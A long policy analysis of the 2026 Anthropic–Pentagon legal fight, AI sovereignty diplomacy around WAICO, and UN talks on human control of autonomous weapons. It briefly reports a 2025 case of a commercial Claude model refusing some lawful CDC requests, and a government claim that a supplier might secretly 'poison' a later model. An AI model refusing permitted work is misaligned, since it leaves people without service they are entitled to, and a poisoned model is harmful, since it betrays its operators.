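Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can make when one side seems likely to win. It suspended Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban and the designation under section 3252. She based it on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire another supplier.

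Her 59-page order of 27 August turned that provisional view into a judgment, on three main grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The government's lawyers argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin found that they had not shown this, because the same limits had been in place for two years while officials vetted and praised the company.
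- **Due process.** The Fifth Amendment required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before it damaged the company's reputation and barred it from contracts. A reply would have corrected a basic mistake. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. In court the government stopped relying on the fear of interference in mid-operation and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version.
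- **The limits of section 3252.** Congress wrote the law against covert sabotage, and a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. Under the Pentagon's own rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written it while he was negotiating the contract.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against the company's viewpoint, because the finding of retaliation was enough.

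Neither ruling settled the original dispute. Lin did not decide whether Claude is fit for autonomous weapons, which kinds of surveillance are lawful, or whether the military should accept a supplier's limits. She protected Anthropic from punishment for its position but gave it no right to a contract on its own terms. She also had no power over the designation under section 4713.

### The D.C. Circuit

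In September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. His statement was consistent with the second designation, which was still in force, though it sounded like defiance of Lin.

The D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend it in April. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. The United States was at war with Iran, and its armed forces were relying heavily on Claude to identify and rank targets. This reliance suggests that the military did need a dependable supply, but it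 is also a reason to doubt that officials thought Claude was sabotaged.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

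The two courts were judging different measures under different statutes. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing a ban on all commercial activity or an order to every agency, and the 2018 law does not require an adversary. There was also some evidence that Claude might refuse lawful work. In 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, although Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem and the military used a different version. Even so, Henderson's reading fits the statute better, because "sabotage" and "manipulate" are odd words for a restriction that the customer has read in the contract and the supplier cannot enforce.

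On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which warns of uncertainty for other contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

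The full court had not answered by late November, so Anthropic entered December 2026 with one designation struck down and the other in force. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its private dealings with defence contractors. The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from what contractors supply for them. The courts have been a partial check, since Lin stopped the broadest measures within a month but the narrower exclusion has lasted since March.

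### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the penalties against Anthropic. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but published red lines that resembled Anthropic's. The contract tied these largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, and OpenAI relied on its own technical safeguards for further protection. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work.

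By the end of August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

The Pentagon's ability to replace Anthropic within months weakens both sides' arguments. The Pentagon could hardly have been at Anthropic's mercy, and Anthropic's refusal gave the public little lasting protection because the military could take the same work to a competitor with looser terms.

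### Who decides how the military uses AI

The government argues that elected leaders, not contractors, should decide how the armed forces act within the law. This applies the legitimacy argument for state control to war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes the argument most carefully. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

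Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander could depend on this in battle. If the few companies that build frontier models all adopted the same limits, they would in effect be making defence policy.

Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for uses it thinks unsafe or wrong. Developers know a good deal about how their models fail, and like a manufacturer that doubts a part will hold, they should be able to say so and decline the order. The government can still buy elsewhere, build its own system or ask Congress to change the law. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A limit to "lawful" uses may also be weak when the executive interprets the law for itself, often in secret.

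The two principles are compatible as long as either side can end the contract. The government's principle justifies cancelling it, and probably also keeping Claude out of systems that contractors build for the military, since the Pentagon would otherwise be bound by terms it had rejected. It does not justify punishing the company's unrelated business. Anthropic's principle entitles it to refuse, but not to remain a supplier if it does.

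The conflict was so bitter because the two sides claimed to want much the same thing. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides disagreed about who could hold the Pentagon to those limits.

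Anthropic demanded human oversight through its exception for weapons, which would have kept Claude from using lethal force without a person's involvement. Hegseth demanded state control, with the government alone deciding how Claude was used, including how much human oversight there would be. The Pentagon can revise its own policy on autonomous weapons, but it could not have changed a contract term without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic wanted the term for that reason, but Hegseth called the need for its consent a "veto power" over military operations.

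The surveillance exception fits this division less neatly. It concerned what a state may do to its citizens, whether or not a person checks each result. But AI could also replace many of the analysts who might have objected to the surveillance.

Even if Anthropic had won the argument over the contract, human oversight would still have depended on the state. The company could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have had to trust the Pentagon to keep a person involved.

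## State sovereignty over AI in international negotiations

Hegseth and Amodei argued over who inside the United States should decide how the military uses AI, and governments have a similar argument with one another. Sovereignty is a state's right to govern its own territory without interference from other states. Diplomats use "AI sovereignty" to mean that this right covers which AI systems companies may supply there and how people and officials may use them. Governments that dislike the phrase often make the same claim, as the United States does whenever it refuses to let an international body regulate American developers.

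### What governments want from the claim

Most countries have no frontier developer, so their citizens use AI from abroad and their governments have to get foreign firms to obey them. China addressed this in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which called on suppliers of AI to respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". China (2025) submitted the Initiative to a UN science commission in two languages. The Chinese version is stronger because it also calls on suppliers to accept the legal jurisdiction of the country they sell to. Without that clause, a company could promise to follow Kenyan privacy law and still insist that only a court in California may hear a Kenyan's complaint.

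A government may also want to keep out rules made abroad or by international bodies. In July 2026 China's industry ministry backed a plan on AI ethics that calls on countries to act "in light of their national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). This is sensible if the conditions are a country's languages or its shortage of engineers, but a government could also cite local conditions to defend censorship to foreign critics. American officials have opposed outside rules more bluntly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

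Sovereignty also gives states an argument for helping to write international AI rules. Mostly rich countries wrote the OECD's AI standard, and the EU's AI Act binds companies around the world although only Europeans elect the parliament that passed it. If AI is a matter for states, and states are legally equal, countries with no AI industry should also help write the rules. The RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, makes a similar argument in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), which welcomes rules that take account of countries still building their digital capacity.

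Finally, a government may want the technology itself. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech given in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) warned against "new historical injustice in AI" and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also promised a weather-warning system for 30 countries and AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League.

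The United States had just made his offer more attractive by interrupting foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the interruption unnerved American executives, who feared it would undermine the government's programme for selling AI abroad. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a government that has downloaded the weights can run the model on its own computers without fear that the supplier will switch it off.

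That independence is limited because the country still needs chips and relies on others to keep publishing better models. Taiwanese companies make 90% of advanced chips, according to Just Security, and the Dutch company ASML has a similar share of the market for the machines that print them. No country, including China and the United States, controls everything it needs.

A government that badly needs access to an AI system has little power to enforce rules on the supplier. Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, can pass any AI law, but a large developer would lose almost nothing by leaving the country.

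### How China's position developed

China has made sovereignty and human control part of its AI diplomacy since 2023, but the emphasis has changed.

| Text | Sovereignty | Human control | International institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Suppliers obey the laws of the countries they sell to | Developers ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | Discuss a new institution within the UN |
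| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | "Respecting national sovereignty" is a principle of the whole plan | "Safety and controllability", with no mention of who controls | The UN is the "main channel" |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | Oppose "overstretching the national security concept" | AI is "always under human control"; prevent "loss of control" | The UN has an important role, alongside a new organisation in Shanghai |

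Much of this is aimed at American export controls. In the 2023 Initiative China opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI, a year after Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Xi makes the same complaint when he speaks of overstretching national security. But a sovereign state can normally decide what its companies export, so the principle of sovereignty does not settle this dispute in China's favour. China also needs a principle that states should not use their control of a technology to hold others back, and the Initiative supplies one by giving all countries "equal rights to develop and use AI".

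The clauses on human control are harder to interpret. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllability" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The 2023 clause places the duty on organisations that research and develop AI. It doesn't mention ministries or police forces that use AI, and it gives people no right to have an official review a machine's decision. A government could therefore fully comply with it and still offer its citizens no human oversight in the sense used in European data law.

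Xi's reference to loss of control is more specific. Arcesati says it is his first known mention of that risk from AI in particular, although she doubts that China's leaders share the worries of Western safety researchers. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the change to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem, and they regulated applications instead. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China has to discuss the dangers that worry everyone else if it wants to lead.

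Both may be right, since a government can adopt a concern partly for show and then find that its engineers and regulators take it seriously. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects China to do more testing of models' capabilities before release. Such testing would be much better evidence than a speech that the concern is sincere, because the current approval rules barely cover capabilities.

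### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), but WAICO is independent of the UN.

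WAICO's founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. Eight more countries followed, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). No major Western economy has signed. Neither has India, the most populous developing country, although WAICO presents itself as the voice of developing countries.

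The fullest legal account of the agreement is by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. It confines WAICO to civilian AI and gives it a range of cooperative tasks:

- matching members that need AI with members that can supply it
- helping members train people and build their own AI capacity
- coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards
- encouraging joint research and open-source development
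- promoting global governance in line with the UN's work

None of these tasks would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, stop a model or penalise a member. Magliveras speculates that WAICO might still produce binding principles, and that the UN could hardly ignore them if it did.

A Council of member states makes the decisions. Two-thirds of the members must attend, and they should decide by consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those present and voting can carry a decision. If all 37 signatories ratified, Dominica's vote would count as much as China's, and a decision could pass with as few as 17 votes, since 25 members would have to attend.

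However, the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With only three members, two would make a quorum and could run the organisation by themselves. Magliveras warns that this would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement, though the problem disappears if most signatories ratify soon.

Money may influence WAICO's decisions more than votes do. Members will pay according to the Universal Postal Union's scale, adjusted for what they can afford, but WAICO may also accept contributions from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves. China hosts the headquarters and has promised training and technology. A member that depends on that help may hesitate to vote against China, even though votes are formally equal.

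Several specialists expect the practical work to matter more than the rules. The day after the signing, China's main planning agency published an eight-point plan for AI cooperation, including on computing power, data and open-source development. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan WAICO's to-do list, although the plan never mentions the organisation. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a container for things China already does with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through the equipment and models that members adopt than through documents. Schaefer says China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have not been very successful, but she thinks this offer is better than most.

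### The American refusal

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump called AI "super intelligence" and described it as almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management. He then rejected regulation, but reports disagree about which kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, has "globalist" instead of "robust".

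Opposition to "globalist" regulation would leave Congress free to pass a strict American law, such as the one Amodei outlined later that month, while opposition to "robust" regulation would rule out that law too. The first reading fits what American officials had been telling the UN, and the second fits Trump's preference for letting companies police themselves. He announced no new policy that would show which he meant.

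There is a reasonable case for refusing global rules on AI. Nearly 200 governments would negotiate slowly about a technology that changes every few months, and some would want rules against political speech. American developers would probably follow the rules more closely than developers in countries without independent courts. A bad global rule is also harder to repeal than a bad national one, because every party has to agree to change it.

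But Washington does not leave AI to the market, or even to each country's own government. A few days before the speech, it moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Renting out those chips might have been legal under the laws of the country where the data centre was located. The United States is therefore defending its own freedom of action more than a general principle that each state should govern AI at home. The same criticism could apply to China if it restricted its open models, which Arcesati says media reports have suggested it may do.

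Xi replied mildly in Shenzhen, urging the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He spoke to the wider APEC meeting mainly about growth, calling for more use of AI in industry and easier movement of data across borders, and offered $20 million for cooperation.

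Xi asked Trump to coordinate with China, not to accept a global regulator. The two countries have nearly all the frontier developers and already have some understandings about military AI to build on. An agreement between them may well be the quickest way to reduce the danger, since it is easier to negotiate than one among all governments. But it would leave out the developing countries whose voice China says it wants to increase.

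### The UN meetings of 2026

The UN's main work on AI comes from General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025), which set up an international scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses AI research, and at the Dialogue governments discuss policy with companies, academics and campaigners. An earlier UN draft (2025) left military AI out of the resolution. Neither body can make law, and Magliveras observes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

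The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026, the week before the WAICO ceremony. The United States and China each in effect defended what their own companies already did. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that the United States argued heavy regulation would prevent breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

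In September the UN human rights chief went further and asked for red lines and a way to verify that states and companies respect them. A red line is a use or capability of AI that everyone agrees to prohibit. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had signed a similar appeal the year before.

Verification is the difficult part of an international agreement on AI. If governments agreed not to train models above some level of capability until they had better safeguards, each country that complied would want to know that its rivals were complying too. Inspectors might have to count chips in data centres, read training records and test unreleased models. A government that insists other states have no say over AI inside its borders could sign the agreement but would have to refuse these inspections.

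Guterres called for a multilateral framework for AI by 2027 in Barbados on 23 November, four days after Trump's speech. The timetable is very ambitious because his term ends on 31 December 2026, which will leave the work to his successor, and because the United States, which has the most advanced developers, has just rejected global rules.

A framework without the United States could still affect American developers. If enough countries adopted the same conditions for selling a model in their markets, these developers would have to meet them or lose the customers, as they already do in the EU. Countries would then be using their sovereignty to limit AI. But the agreement would have little effect on models that developers trained and used only in the United States, and some of the worst risks may come from those models.

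### Binding limits or a shield

International law has long allowed states to accept international rules without giving up their sovereignty, though governments sometimes talk as if any such rule took it away. In 1923, in the case of the steamship *Wimbledon*, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Germany had not abandoned its sovereignty by promising in a treaty to keep the Kiel Canal open, because the ability to make such promises is part of being sovereign. Even the Soviet Union, which guarded its secrets more closely than almost any other state, allowed American inspectors under a 1987 treaty to live near a missile factory at Votkinsk and check what came out of it.

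A state's claim to govern AI can therefore be the first step towards a binding limit, but the state can equally well use that claim to justify refusing one.

Kenya and Vietnam have both signed the WAICO agreement. China's clause about foreign suppliers would help Kenya make a foreign chatbot company follow Kenya's data protection law, but it would equally help Vietnam make foreign chatbots keep to the Communist Party line. No interpretation of "strictly abide by their laws" would help Kenya protect privacy without also helping Vietnam censor. Separating the two would require a rights exception, which a government that censors would probably oppose.

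Human control has the same problem. Chinese police have used facial recognition and other tracking systems to follow protests, according to Just Security. If an officer reviewed every match before anyone was arrested, the system would be under human control by any ordinary definition. That review could correct the system's mistakes, but it would not make correctly identified protesters any safer, because the officer would be working for the people they were protesting against.

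Any such promise can be judged by whether it restricts the government that makes it and whether anyone outside that government can check compliance. China's Initiative places some restrictions on governments, calling on states to be prudent about military AI and opposing the use of AI to interfere in other countries, but it provides no way to check compliance. WAICO has no inspectors either. The American position contains no restrictions to check. The human rights chief's proposal would meet both conditions, but it has the least support from the two governments that matter most.

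### Human rights and the reply of smaller states

In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues that China's idea of digital sovereignty amounts to governance free of international human rights law. WAICO can promote this idea without replacing the UN or the EU. It can train officials, coordinate research and set technical standards, and over some years its members' practices may come to be accepted as normal. Caster finds it particularly worrying that Serbia, a European state, was among WAICO's founders.

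The record of some signatories supports him. Russia and Belarus agreed in June 2025 to develop AI based on "fundamental and traditional values", the same reason they give for blocking parts of the internet. Iran has announced a national AI platform that could keep working if the country lost its connection to the global network. The platform might protect Iranians from foreign sanctions, but it would also make it easier for their government to cut them off from that network, as it did during the protests of January 2026.

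Respect for cultures doesn't fully answer the objection. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not undermine the uniqueness of different countries' cultures. Yet at a conference in Beijing the previous November, companies had advertised surveillance tools, including speech recognition for China's ethnic minorities. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model with its government's data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. She finds it hard to imagine that Beijing would support this, however often it calls for diversity. Sovereignty protects what a government recognises as the national culture, but other people in the territory may need protection from that government.

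Smaller states can reply that the existing arrangements exclude them, although their citizens use the same models as everyone else. Western governments also ask them to trust rules made elsewhere, while Washington can cut off their access to a model without warning. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as speaking for developing countries "who are being left behind in the AI race". Costigan argues that such an offer appeals to any country without a frontier developer, which includes most countries.

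This reply is strong as a complaint about who makes the rules, and joining WAICO lets a country act on it with fairly little commitment. A member keeps its own laws, can still work with the UN and American companies, and can leave after a year's notice. Signing does not in itself make a country an ally of Chinese censorship. Brazil, for instance, has its own $4 billion AI plan, and campaigners there are pressing the government to include protections for fundamental rights.

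But the reply is about equality between governments, while Caster objects to what governments do to people. A seat for Tanzania's government gives a Tanzanian journalist no way to challenge a system that tracks her. Western governments could address both complaints by offering developing countries a real share in writing the rules and affordable access to models, in return for rights that individuals can enforce. They could try this through the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is open to countries outside Europe.

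If all 37 WAICO signatories ratified and voted, 13 could block a decision, so Brazil, South Africa and like-minded governments might stop a technical standard that made surveillance easier. To add a protection for human rights, they would need 25 votes, including some from governments that would have to change how they use AI.

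## Human control of weapons as a diplomatic commitment

Because armies already own their weapons, diplomats argue mainly about human oversight. Since 2013 they have debated whether a person must decide when a weapon kills. Governments now promise in bilateral statements and in a UN text that people will stay in control, but usually only the government that makes such a promise can see whether it is kept.

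### What would make control meaningful

The disarmament group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in spring 2013, in a critique of British policy. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what that control would consist of. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls the weapon in some sense, even if he knows nothing about the target. In November 2013 Article 36 told UN delegates that, for each attack, the operator must have enough information about the target and its surroundings, start the attack by a deliberate act, and be accountable for the result.

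The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility, on which people control what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons and is genuinely their own. For a machine, this becomes two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
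- **Tracing.** Its acts must trace back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understood what it could do and knew that others could rightly hold them responsible.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone along ten kilometres of road to destroy enemy fuel trucks. The drone identifies trucks by their shape and heat, and hits a tanker carrying drinking water to a village. The commander wanted to spare civilians, but the drone could not tell fuel tankers from water tankers, so the strike fails the tracking condition. Whether it also fails tracing depends on what people knew. If the commander knew that the drone confused the two kinds of tanker, the strike traces back to the commander, who is to blame. But if the engineers had tested the drone only in empty desert and the commander trusted their results, perhaps nobody understood how it would behave near a village.

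Adding an operator to approve the strike might not have helped. An operator with ten seconds to judge a blurred image labelled "fuel truck" would be in the loop, but the strike could still fail both conditions. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun in empty waters, knowing that it fires at anything approaching at the speed of a missile, may satisfy both without approving any shots. Tracking and tracing are therefore a better test than whether a person is in the loop, but they are harder to write into a treaty. An inspector can see whether a weapon has a firing button, but to judge the two conditions they would also have to study the software, the tests and what the commander had learned from them.

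### The American standard

The United States had chosen different wording in November 2012, when Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 version keeps that phrase and also requires realistic testing and, for most autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack under an operator's supervision are exempt from these approvals, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive them in cases of urgent military need.

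The directive does not require a human in the loop. American officials say that what is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment over the use of force differs from manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the drone, the road and the hour, then let the drone select which trucks to hit. The officials add that a self-guiding weapon may hit its target more accurately than one steered by a person. This is reasonable, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept part of it, since they do not insist on a person at the trigger either.

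The weakness of the American standard is that the Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive at any time. This is partly why Anthropic wanted its exception for autonomous weapons in a contract. The question will come up more often because the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

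### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Each government published this in its own summary of the meeting, in very similar words, but the leaders did not sign a treaty. The United States, Britain and France had already made the commitment for their own nuclear weapons in 2022, and six months before the Lima meeting an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it.

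The commitment covers only the decision to launch, not the systems that inform it. If an AI warning system indicated that missiles would land in 12 minutes, a president would still decide whether to launch, but on evidence that nobody had time to check.

Under Trump, the two governments took up AI more generally, agreeing in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on it. In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, both announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These measures are meant to give each government someone to contact when something has gone wrong, and neither requires a person to take part in any decision.

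The broadest promise came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on CNBC the next day in two quite different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". Taken literally, this covers every shot by every AI-guided drone. He then said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a general to approve a campaign and then let software choose thousands of targets.

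Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI, reported by EconoTimes, is broader than Bessent's account because it is not limited to armed forces, but it is vaguer and does not confirm either of Bessent's versions. China has also defined unacceptable autonomy very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described the weapons it would ban as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their use, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expected. A weapon with an off switch would not fit that description, so American and Chinese officials could both sincerely say that humans are in control and mean very different things.

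The written record is thin. Both governments' summaries include the nuclear commitment, and both governments announced the September channel. The detail about Shenzhen comes from Bessent's interview. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

### The UN text

The UN talks have produced a text that 128 governments accept. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch met formally for 30 days to work on a draft.

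The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It still counts a weapon as autonomous if a person has set the parameters of the target. The draft forbids the use of any such weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It also says that states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures such as these:

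- They should use the weapon under a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- They should prevent the system from significantly changing the parameters of its mission by itself.
- They should be able to switch it off in time, or build it to disable itself.
- They should keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

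Most of these measures are limits that people set in advance, and none requires a person to approve each target. Setting limits in advance is sensible for a weapon that may be too fast or too far away for anyone to correct. In the fuel truck example, the commander would have had to choose a shorter road, or one that villagers did not use.

The central phrase joins the Americans' "judgment" to the campaigners' "control" without settling their dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by campaigners who follow the talks, records that the chair asked whether people could exercise control before the system selected a target. By September 2026 the group seemed to have answered yes. Italy's delegate described control and judgment as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting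 Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting that month.

The group adopted its final text early on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it. The text still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, but it drops the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

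The last four deletions matter most. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and took part in the talks, had argued in August that these requirements helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice (ICRC, 2026). These requirements are also close to what tracking and tracing need. A commander cannot know whether a drone will respond to the right facts if its behaviour is unpredictable, and investigators cannot find out who understood a strike if nobody can reconstruct why it happened.

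The final text also covers just the laws of war, which apply only in armed conflict. It would not apply to a police force that used the same drone against a crowd in peacetime. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution of the previous December, had affirmed that human rights law also applies to these weapons.

Opponents of a treaty did not get everything they wanted. On the last day, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, so a state could not avoid it by calling an attack drone a surveillance tool. According to the United Nations transcript, he also said that the definition would exclude a drone sent against a particular column of trucks that an officer has identified, but include one told to hunt for fuel trucks in general.

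Turkey's delegate then said that the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard, did not require constant direct control of a weapon, and did not oblige anyone to share source code. A government that reads the text this way can endorse all of it without changing any of its weapons.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Support had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 members. During the conference the campaign Stop Killer Robots put the number at 98, as JURIST's *UN arms conference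 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, but this includes states merely open to a binding text.

| Governments | What they wanted | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding protocol | Nobody wrote the laws of war for machines that choose targets |
| France, Switzerland | Binding and non-binding parts together, though Switzerland's aim remained a binding instrument | A mixed text could win wider agreement |
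| India | More time for structured talks | Technology is changing, states face different threats, and rules should not hold back legitimate research |
| United States | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines | Legal and technical questions need more work, and sharing practice builds confidence |
| Russia | More discussion, without new restrictions | Existing law is enough, and states should choose their own methods of control |

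Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc. China had said in September that it supported developing rules under the Convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, but it had not said whether it would sign a treaty.

Russia's legal argument is stronger than its critics admit, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and much of the UN text repeats this. But those laws mostly specify what harm a commander must avoid and do not settle how much of the decision a commander may leave to a machine. Austria's delegate warned in September that this gap would lead each state to interpret the law in its own way. The states that resist a treaty include several leading arms producers, which would have to give up the most.

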